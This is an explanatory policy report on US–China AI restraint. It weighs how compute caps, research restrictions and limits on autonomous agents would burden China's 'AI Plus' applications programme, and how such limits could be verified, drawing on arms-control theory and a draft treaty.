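# Designing AI restraint terms that cost little to a state focused on AI applications

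## A state that puts AI applications first, and the limits under discussion

International proposals to restrain artificial intelligence mostly target the most capable systems, which only a few companies in a few countries can build. An applications-focused state is one whose AI policy puts wide use in the economy and government ahead of building the most capable system. It wants AI in factories, clinics and tax offices, and it can accept someone else owning the best model. Such a state might sign limits that a state racing for the lead would refuse, because it would be giving up something it does not much want. But a limit may be easy to accept because it leaves dangerous activities unrestricted, in which case signing it would achieve little.

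China is the main case. Its government has published a national programme built around AI applications, and its companies are close enough to the lead that an agreement without them would restrain little. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that China's best models were several months or more behind the American ones (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*).

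### How developers make a model and put it to work

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, the developer's computers adjust those numbers over and over until the model predicts its training data well. Engineers measure the effort in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that goes into a model. (FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of a chip. A slow cluster that runs for a year can spend as much training compute as a fast one that runs for a month.)

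For a language model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, a token being a fragment of a word, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Inference, which means running the trained model, takes only about 2 × N FLOP per token. A thousand-token answer takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the developer could serve some 30 billion such answers before inference used as much compute as training. Many Chinese developers reduce the compute per token further with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token.

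Thirty billion answers is about twenty for each person in China. A country that put AI into every office and workshop would soon use far more compute for inference than for any one training run. It would need a great many chips even if it never trained a world-leading model, so a limit on the number of chips would restrict it much more than a limit on the size of training runs.

Post-training comes between initial training and use. The developer trains an existing model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Applications depend on post-training because it turns a general model into a decent programmer or a hospital assistant. A developer can also use it to add skills that nobody outside the developer would want the model to have.

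A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable in existence at a given time, so a model can lose the label when better ones appear. An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using software tools, with little human direction. An agent asked to fix a program would find the fault, rewrite the code, test it and install the new version, whereas a chatbot might only explain how to fix it. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or lasting loss of human control, caused by misuse of AI, the AI's own behaviour or the use of AI in war. Fraud, bias and job losses matter to governments but fall outside this definition.

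### AI Plus

On 26 August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its Opinions on "AI Plus", the national programme to spread AI through the economy and public services. The name follows the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015 and refers to combining AI with a sector, such as manufacturing or health care. Patrick Zhang's newsletter Geopolitechs carries an English translation. The State Council names six areas.

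| Area | Some of what the State Council asks for |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models; AI tools for research and development; new methods in philosophy and the social sciences |
| Industrial development | AI in design, pilot testing, production and operations; farm robots and drones |
| Consumption | Intelligent assistants; connected cars, AI phones, home robots, wearables |
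| Social well-being | AI teachers, assisted diagnosis, skills training, assessment of the risk to jobs |
| Governance | Government services, public tendering, disaster warning, public security |
| Global cooperation | Open-source AI, help for developing countries, a primary role for the United Nations |

The State Council's targets are for the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. (An intelligent terminal is a device with AI built in, such as a phone, a car or a robot.) The 2035 target has no percentage, only the goal that China will have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and society". The State Council does not say what the two percentages are measured against. Zhang takes the 2027 figure to mean over 70% of people in China, which is a natural guess, though the translated sentence would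 fit firms or devices about as well. The milestones also do not define an agent, and a fairly limited customer-service assistant may count.

This vagueness is normal, according to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policymaking at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he describes documents of this kind as one half of a "call and response". The leadership announces a priority. Local officials who want promotion then buy, subsidise and pilot whatever seems to fit, and private investors invest where the officials spend. On this account, the percentages are a signal, and nobody expects to audit them.

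Sheehan also doubts that the usual methods will work as well this time. He cites figures from the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that show Chinese fiscal revenue falling from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Integrating a language model into a factory's operations is also far harder than signing up a restaurant to a delivery app, the typical achievement of Internet Plus. Sheehan sees some grounds for optimism, since the richer cities still have cash and are home to most of the AI companies. But if he is right, the obstacles are money and the slow work of integration. Better models would make integration somewhat easier, but owning the best model in the world would probably do little for a provincial hospital that is struggling to pay its bills.

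AI Plus also covers the development of AI, not only its use. The State Council's section on foundations asks for stronger general models that perform better on complex tasks and train more efficiently, and for the "large-scale deployment of ultra-large intelligent-computing clusters". A ministry that wanted to support frontier development could cite this section as its authority.

### What Beijing wants, and what the companies want

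Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will speed up many sectors at once, and are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Sheehan reaches a similar view, pointing out that the State Council does not cite AGI as the driver of the changes it wants and pays little attention to frontier development. Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University and a prominent Chinese voice on AI strategy, also reads the policy as aimed at diffusion.

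The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington institute that follows Chinese politics, reads the same policy as combining diffusion with the pursuit of general AI. A more suspicious possibility, which Sheehan credits to the analyst Julian Gewirtz among others, is that the public talk of applications is a smoke screen for an AGI programme. Sheehan concedes that he cannot rule this out, but argues that AI Plus will be the Party's largest call on scarce money, chips, talent and official attention in the coming years, and that a government which secretly cared most about AGI would be unlikely to direct all of that at applications. This is a better argument than the silence about AGI, because such a government could easily keep quiet about its aim but would sacrifice a great deal by running a national campaign for something else. The argument is weaker against Jamestown's reading, since a government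 can rank diffusion first and still want general AI.

The companies' goals have to be considered separately from the state's. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, goes further, naming superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability, as his goal. Alibaba's budget is modest by American standards. Chan puts its plan at more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent approximately $80 billion in 2025. Wu does not speak for the State Council, so his statements are not evidence of Beijing's intentions, nor is AI Plus evidence that Alibaba would not mind a limit.

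The distinction affects who would bear the burden of a limit. If Beijing accepted a ceiling on large training runs, it would affect Alibaba and DeepSeek immediately, but the ministries only later, through whatever those firms failed to supply. The state could also lose private investment that AI Plus needs. Sheehan reports that many private investors felt burned by erratic policy between 2018 and 2023 and are reluctant to trust the government again. A sudden order to the country's best laboratories to stop growing would not help restore that trust.

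The allocation of computing power would be better evidence for deciding between the readings than more official statements, which probably won't settle the question because both camps can find support in the Opinions. If Beijing cares mainly about use, most state-backed chips should go to inference and to specialised models of moderate size, and companies should have to fund the largest training runs themselves. If it also wants general AI, ministries should be reserving big clusters for one or two laboratories and paying for training runs that have no likely customer.

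Scarcity currently makes this test less reliable, because a country that cannot get the chips for a frontier run behaves much like a country that does not want one. Chan attributes the Chinese emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to American export controls and a shortage of capital, and only partly to policy. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, claims that Chinese buyers have placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Washington will license to them. This could reflect a weak appetite for frontier training, but it could equally reflect Beijing steering customers towards Huawei, which is closer to Bessent's own explanation. Bessent also has an interest in making the controls look successful. China's chip programme is weak evidence either way, because the same hardware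 can serve a hospital's assistant or a frontier laboratory. But Chan, citing the market researchers IDC, puts domestic chips at 41% of the Chinese market in 2025. If their output grows as planned, Beijing will have real choices about who gets them, and outsiders will be able to learn something from those choices.

Another test would be to offer the government a limit that really did spare applications. A government that wanted only applications would probably negotiate over exemptions and inspections, while one that wanted frontier AI would object to the limit itself. The test is imperfect because a government that wanted only applications might also refuse, either out of distrust or because it thought the limit would preserve an American lead.

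On current evidence, Beijing most likely puts diffusion first and treats general AI as at most a second aim, left largely to companies. That makes China an applications-focused state, but it doesn't show that Beijing would give up nothing by accepting a limit on frontier development. Beijing also formed this preference during a chip shortage and may not keep it once the shortage ends.

### The limits, and the state of the talks

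The restraints under discussion fall into three families:

- A compute cap forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP.
- Restrictions on AI research slow the search for better methods, and in particular automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems.
- Limits on autonomous agents confine what such systems may do without a person's approval.

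Each of these limits overlaps with some part of AI Plus. The State Council wants very large computing clusters, though it does not ask for training runs of any particular size. It also wants more efficient training methods, and intelligent tools throughout research and development. Limits on agents are the most awkward, because agents appear by name in the 2027 and 2030 targets. A compute cap would have to be set quite low before it interfered with a target, but a badly drafted limit on agents could interfere with one as soon as it took effect.

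As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not announced a joint limit on training, research or building agents. They do have a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and some shared statements about human control.

US and Chinese officials held an earlier dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Official talks lapsed for more than two years, until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, called the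 length of that gap remarkable given the pace of the technology and the growing number of incidents.

In September 2026, around Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced that they would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side, and they are almost identical, though the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the State Council called it AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported that China's commerce ministry considers a first session to have taken place during the trade talks of 20 to 23 September, with the next due before the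 end of November.

Bessent has suggested serious subjects for the dialogue, including protocols for responding to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). All of this is information-sharing. The incident channel comes into use only after something has gone wrong. A week after the speech, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

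The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, added little on AI development. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. The AsiaOne report of his remarks does not mention another session of the dialogue.

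Neither leader has shown much interest in going further. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Beijing favours a central role for the United Nations in AI governance but has rejected calls for a slowdown.

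The existing hard constraints are one-sided. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to cover computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. On 3 December, US officials met with six companies, all American, that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the agenda already includes tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

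## Weighing what a limit costs against what it prevents

If the dialogue between Washington and Beijing produces a draft limit on AI development, each government will have to judge what it would give up by signing and what it would get in return. A term that requires a government to give up little may also prevent very little, so the sacrifice and the effect need separate measures.

### Four kinds of cost

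The most visible cost of a limit is the value of the uses it immediately makes illegal. A rule requiring a person to approve any spending by AI agents, for example, would force a logistics company to put clerks back into its purchasing department. The company knows how much that would cost and will tell the ministry.

A limit may slow improvement in the uses of AI that stay legal. For example, a hospital could keep using its AI assistant, but in 2030 that assistant might be less accurate than the one the hospital could have bought without the limit. Nobody sees the better assistant, so opponents of a limit can exaggerate this loss and supporters can ignore it.

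A limit also requires companies to keep records and governments to pay inspectors, but the greater drawback may be what the inspectors learn. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections could provide reassurance, but they could also be used for spying. The two governments had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

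Finally, a limit may weaken the state relative to a rival. If AI can amplify a state's power, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) assume in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, this cost could easily exceed the other three combined. In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked at a think-tank event why Xi Jinping tolerates even a slim American lead if AI will transform the economy as the laboratories claim. Rinehart answers that Beijing is competing over adoption instead.

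This last cost depends on whether the United States also signs and complies. China could lose a great deal if the United States stays out or secretly breaks the limit. If both countries comply, China might lose nothing and could even gain, since it is behind and the gap would have less room to grow.

### Delay as the measure of effect

The effect of a term is the number of years by which it postpones a stated dangerous capability:

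delay = year the capability arrives with the term − year it would arrive without the term

The capability has to be specific enough to test for, such as "a system that can shut down a national power grid without human help" rather than "dangerous AI", or its arrival can't be dated. The relevant date is when the first developer anywhere achieves it. If a state holds its own companies back for five years but a foreign company achieves the capability on schedule, the limit hasn't delayed it. One term can also delay some capabilities more than others, perhaps by four years for one that needs enormous training runs and not at all for one that developers can add to an existing model in post-training.

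While methods keep improving, few limits could do more than delay what they are meant to prevent. The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Three extra years are worth a lot if grid operators use them to repair their software, but rather little if everyone just waits.

Suppose a state is comparing two restraint terms, each lasting five years. The light term forbids only training runs far larger than anyone is planning. The strict term sets a much lower cap and adds inspections and some restrictions on research. The numbers below are invented, and costs are in billions of yuan over the five years.

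| | Light term | Strict term |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that become illegal now | 0 | 10 |
| Slower improvement of permitted uses | 10 | 60 |
| Inspection and compliance | 5 | 40 |
| Position lost against a rival | 5 | 30 |
| Total cost | 20 | 140 |
| Delay | 3 months | 3 years |
| Cost per year of delay | 80 | about 47 |

The light term costs a seventh as much as the strict one, but it is never the state's best choice. If the state values a year of delay at V billion yuan, its net gain in billions of yuan is 0.25V − 20 from the light term and 3V − 140 from the strict one. The strict term leaves the state better off than the light one once V exceeds about 44, and better off than signing neither once V exceeds about 47. Below 47 the state should sign neither, because the light term yields a net gain only when V exceeds 80.

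A government might still prefer the light term because it is easy to announce. Governments also tend to count only the benefits that reach their own people. If a year of delay were worth 200 billion yuan to the world and the state counted a fifth of that, V would be 40. The state would then refuse both terms, even though other countries would gain more than enough from the strict one to compensate the state for accepting it.

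The ranking is sensitive to the cost of slower improvement. If that cost were more than 160 billion yuan under the strict term, instead of 60 billion, the strict term would become the more expensive one per year of delay. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much value applications can get from existing models.

### What holds applications back

Scott Singer, a colleague of Sheehan's at the Carnegie Endowment, expects AI Plus to fall short for the same two reasons, money and integration, which have little to do with model quality. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) attributes much of Internet Plus's success to venture capital. Investors were creating an average of 238 new funds a year, and China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. In early 2025, by contrast, venture funding for Chinese AI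 start-ups was nearly 50% lower than a year earlier, and the second quarter's $4.7 billion was the lowest in a decade. Indebted local governments will struggle to fill the gap.

Singer's example of integration is a hospital, which would need months or years of development to fit a language model to medical workflows, regulations and existing computer systems. A broad restriction on AI research might well cover this work, since it is research and development. A compute cap would leave most of it unaffected, because the hospital's engineers are adapting a model rather than training a bigger one.

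Evidence from outside China supports the same conclusion. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating earnings was still 37%. That figure includes smaller organisations, where the share scaling agents stayed at 22%, so large companies' earnings may have benefited somewhat without moving the overall figure. Counting "any effect" also misses companies whose gains grew from small to large, although the share reporting a significant impact worth at least 5% of earnings was also flat, at about 6%.

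Even so, the models on sale improved a good deal during that year, while the earnings figure barely moved. Eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them more productive, so the tools seem to work, but the gains don't reach most companies' accounts. The few organisations that do profit tend to redesign their workflows around AI. McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and its figures are self-reported, but the pattern fits Singer's hospital.

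Factories, which matter greatly to AI Plus, are further behind. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in IT and only 3% in manufacturing. Part of the difference must come from respondents whose employers have no factories. But manufacturing was also one of the three functions in which companies using AI most often reported lower costs, which suggests that existing systems have value there that many manufacturers have yet to collect. (The question about costs covered AI of every kind, not only agents.)

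China's own adoption figures are mostly counts of users. The China Internet Network Information Center, the official source of internet statistics, reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, up by 266 million in six months, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports 602 million by December, or 42.8% of the population. The number of users grew by about a third as much in the second half of the year as in the first. The June report described wide use in search, writing, office work and smart devices, but more exploratory use in farming, manufacturing and scientific research (Malay Mail, 2025).

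Data on Chinese companies are thinner. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, which summarises a working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, reports that 1,177 generative AI services had been registered with the Chinese regulator by early 2026, nearly a quarter of them from state-linked bodies. It also describes UBTECH, a robot maker that received 200 million yuan from the city of Liuzhou. UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. These figures measure supply rather than use, since a registered service may have few users and a new robot may spend its first year in trials. Chen and Rithmire also find that deployment is concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai.

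No published study appears to separate the effects of slow adoption from those of weak models. Such a study would have to change one and hold the other fixed, for instance by giving similar factories models of different ages and comparing their output. Until someone does this, slow adoption could mean that managers are sensibly waiting for better models.

They may have good reason to wait. If an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. That rises to 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and to 98% at 99.9%. A factory manager who would reject the first agent but buy the last will look like a slow adopter until the model improves. High prices can also delay adoption. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs, including the cost of tokens, had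 constrained their use of AI.

Making AI agents reliable and cheap requires further development, but not necessarily larger training runs. Developers can improve reliability through post-training and workplace testing, and lower prices through better chips and more efficient methods. A compute cap would permit much of this work, but a restriction on research could block a large part of it.

Adoption is probably the main constraint for the next few years, at least in offices. The case for waiting for better models is stronger in factories and for agents, where one mistake can be expensive. A state would therefore lose little from slower model improvement at first, and more as companies caught up with the models they already had. The same limit could do little economic harm if it lasted three years and a great deal if it lasted fifteen.

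### Why states can limit some technologies and not others

Inspection is far more burdensome for some technologies than for others. Almost all technology is dual-use, with both military and civilian applications, yet states have managed to limit some of it. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties of a technology explain these differences.

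Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is low when the two look alike, come from the same development process and follow the same pattern of deployment, or when a state can quickly convert one into the other. Inspectors then need more access to catch a cheat. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". States in this position need intrusive inspections, but the inspections would reveal too much for them to allow.

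| | Military and civilian uses look different | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets after 1970: limits with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships: limits that states checked through their own intelligence | Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: talks or proposals but no agreement |

The test covered 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biological weapons led to an agreement, and that agreement has no verification protocol.

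The most persuasive cases are those in which the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so Washington demanded inspections of both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were at well-known launch centres, so American negotiators dropped the demand and the two sides agreed on limits. Satellite technology, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, even as the same governments signed missile treaties.

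The evidence on AI itself is weaker. Vaynman and Volpe exclude enabling technologies, such as electricity, from their cases, and AI is largely an enabling technology. Their prediction that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges" is therefore an extrapolation. They concede that states had little to gain from limiting the excluded technologies, so the lack of treaties on them proves little. The same doubt applies to motor vehicles, which they include among the five cases in the dead zone.

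### How well the theory fits training, research and agents

Vaynman and Volpe are concerned with the line between military and civilian uses, as is *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because the same models and hardware serve both. This is a serious objection to a ban on military AI, but a compute cap largely avoids it by applying to every run above a certain size, whoever ordered it. Under a cap, inspectors have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted computing, whether military or civilian. Someone could hide a forbidden activity in any application that a treaty spares, so sparing applications reduces the first two costs but tends to increase the cost of inspection.

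Training only partly fits the theory. Daley points out that a large training cluster is a visible industrial plant, with thousands of chips and heavy power and cooling needs. In that respect it resembles a missile silo. But the same cluster may also run commercial products and intelligence analysis, and an inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a developer could split a run among several small data centres, or a state could disguise training as inference. Inspecting the chips may help with this.

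If AI Plus succeeded, the problem would get worse. As more very large clusters served factories and ministries, a cluster that trained a frontier model would stand out less, and inspections would expose more of the economy. Satellites followed the same path in the 1970s. If training does too, a cap is easier to verify now than it will be in ten years.

Research belongs much more clearly in the dead zone. An experiment to improve a bank's chatbot can involve the same staff, code and computers as one that leads to a better frontier model. A laboratory can turn the first into the second just by applying the result to a larger training run. Satellites cannot observe this, and an inspector would have to read the code and experimental records, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

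Because training and research differ so much, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes too far when it uses the theory to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more hopeful, hypothesizing that compute is more closely tied to specific risks in military systems than in general ones, so compute limits could restrain military AI without restricting other AI. Even if this is right, inspectors would still have to tell military runs from civilian ones, which is the original difficulty.

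Permitted and forbidden agents are even harder to tell apart. An operator can turn one into the other by switching off the step at which a person approves the agent's actions, and the State Council wants agents in use almost everywhere. In their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments create a visible difference by policy, much as the superpowers did unintentionally when they put missiles in silos. Military AI could run on separate networks and hardware or carry marks that inspectors can detect, and a cartel of leading states and companies would enforce the standards. Highly autonomous agents could carry similar marks. These would help honest operators prove that they comply, but an operator who wanted to cheat could leave them off.

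Vaynman and Volpe earlier suggested regulating behaviour instead of capability. States would watch for the effects of an agent's actions, such as a break-in at a foreign company, and respond. This rule would burden an applications-focused state very little, since its factories could use any agent whose actions didn't have such effects. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the response comes only after the damage. Developers could also go on building more capable agents almost as fast as before, except where the threat of punishment made them more cautious.

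## Caps on training compute

A compute cap is the simplest of these restraints to write down. It needs a limit, a way to count operations towards it, and a way to detect violations. The limit determines which models a country gives up. But for a state that mainly wants applications, verification could easily be a greater burden than losing those models.

### Counting the operations

For a mixture-of-experts model, the 6 × N × D rule counts only the active parameters, meaning those that the model uses for each token:

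training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to correct that parameter. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and its training data ran to 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

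Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the training compute of AI models, arrives at 3.4 × 10²⁴.

Confusing active with total parameters produces large errors in compute estimates. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Using active parameters, the rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who mistakenly used the total would get 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and conclude that DeepSeek was close to matching the largest known American run.

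Governments care about what a model can do, and compute is only a stand-in for that. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends using compute because capability tests miss dangers nobody thought to test for, whereas regulators can act on compute before the model exists. It accepts that better methods will make any fixed threshold outdated. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that a model with at most 16 billion active parameters already performs on a par with V4-Pro. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before.

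Legislators already use compute thresholds, notably in the EU's AI Act, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes signs that China may be considering them too. Those thresholds trigger extra scrutiny, while a cap would use the same calculation of training compute to prohibit training runs above a limit.

### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It comes with a commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would sign first and recruit other countries afterwards. The draft has four main numbers:

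- Developers may not train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- They may not use more than 10²³ FLOP to post-train an existing model.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs advance approval, and inspectors may monitor it.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside a declared, monitored site.

An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a set of that size to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

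Chips are rarely busy all the time. At half use, 16 H100s deliver

16 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

They would therefore need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, five months to reach 10²³ and four years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days for 10²² and two years for 10²⁴, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on the same chips. Their figures better show what a cheat could do. Under the draft, developers could not use low precision to reduce the count, because inspectors would take the higher of the number of operations actually performed and the 16-bit equivalent. An 8-bit operation would therefore count in full.

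A limit of 16 H100 chips may seem far too low. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need some 2,000 years to match it, and Grok 4 has not caused a catastrophe. Even if training methods became ten times more efficient, 64 chips would take around 50 years to train an equally capable model, so a limit of 64 would appear to leave a wide safety margin.

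This objection assumes that methods improve tenfold and then stop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 64 chips could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in about two years. The higher limit is safe only if the treaty's separate restrictions on research hold. Even then it may not be safe, because the danger may begin well below Grok 4's level.

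The thresholds are low mainly because it is unclear where the danger begins. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws, the formulas developers use to forecast the results of larger runs, predict how well a model will guess its test data but not whether it can design a weapon, and they assume that methods and data stay the same. AI companies had also begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI also expected such a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a more capable model.

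These are good reasons for a low cap on training, but they support the 16-chip rule less well, because MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters that small. The rule would restrict honest companies while cheats evaded it, so it would serve a country with many honest companies poorly. Other proposals set a much higher threshold for clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, as a typical figure.

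### Three places to put the cap

How much a cap would burden China depends on how large Chinese training runs already are. Most of the figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, shown with its confidence labels. The two DeepSeek-V4 figures come from applying the counting rule to the company's report.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
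| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Counting rule |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai (Zhipu) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Counting rule |

Larger Chinese runs may exist, since Epoch AI warns that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse than its coverage of others. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, probably came from one of these larger runs. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design, gives it 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the run took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

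A cap above the largest known runs, say at 10²⁷ FLOP, would not restrict Chinese developers for some time. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If Chinese runs grew that fast from Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, they would reach 10²⁷ in spring 2028, and a shortage of chips could delay this further. American companies would reach the cap much sooner. If their runs grew at the same rate from Grok 4, released in July 2025, one would have passed 10²⁷ by the end of that year. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, because Epoch AI lists the compute of most recent American models as unknown. The American companies would have to disclose how much compute their largest runs use before the two governments could agree on a cap just above current levels.

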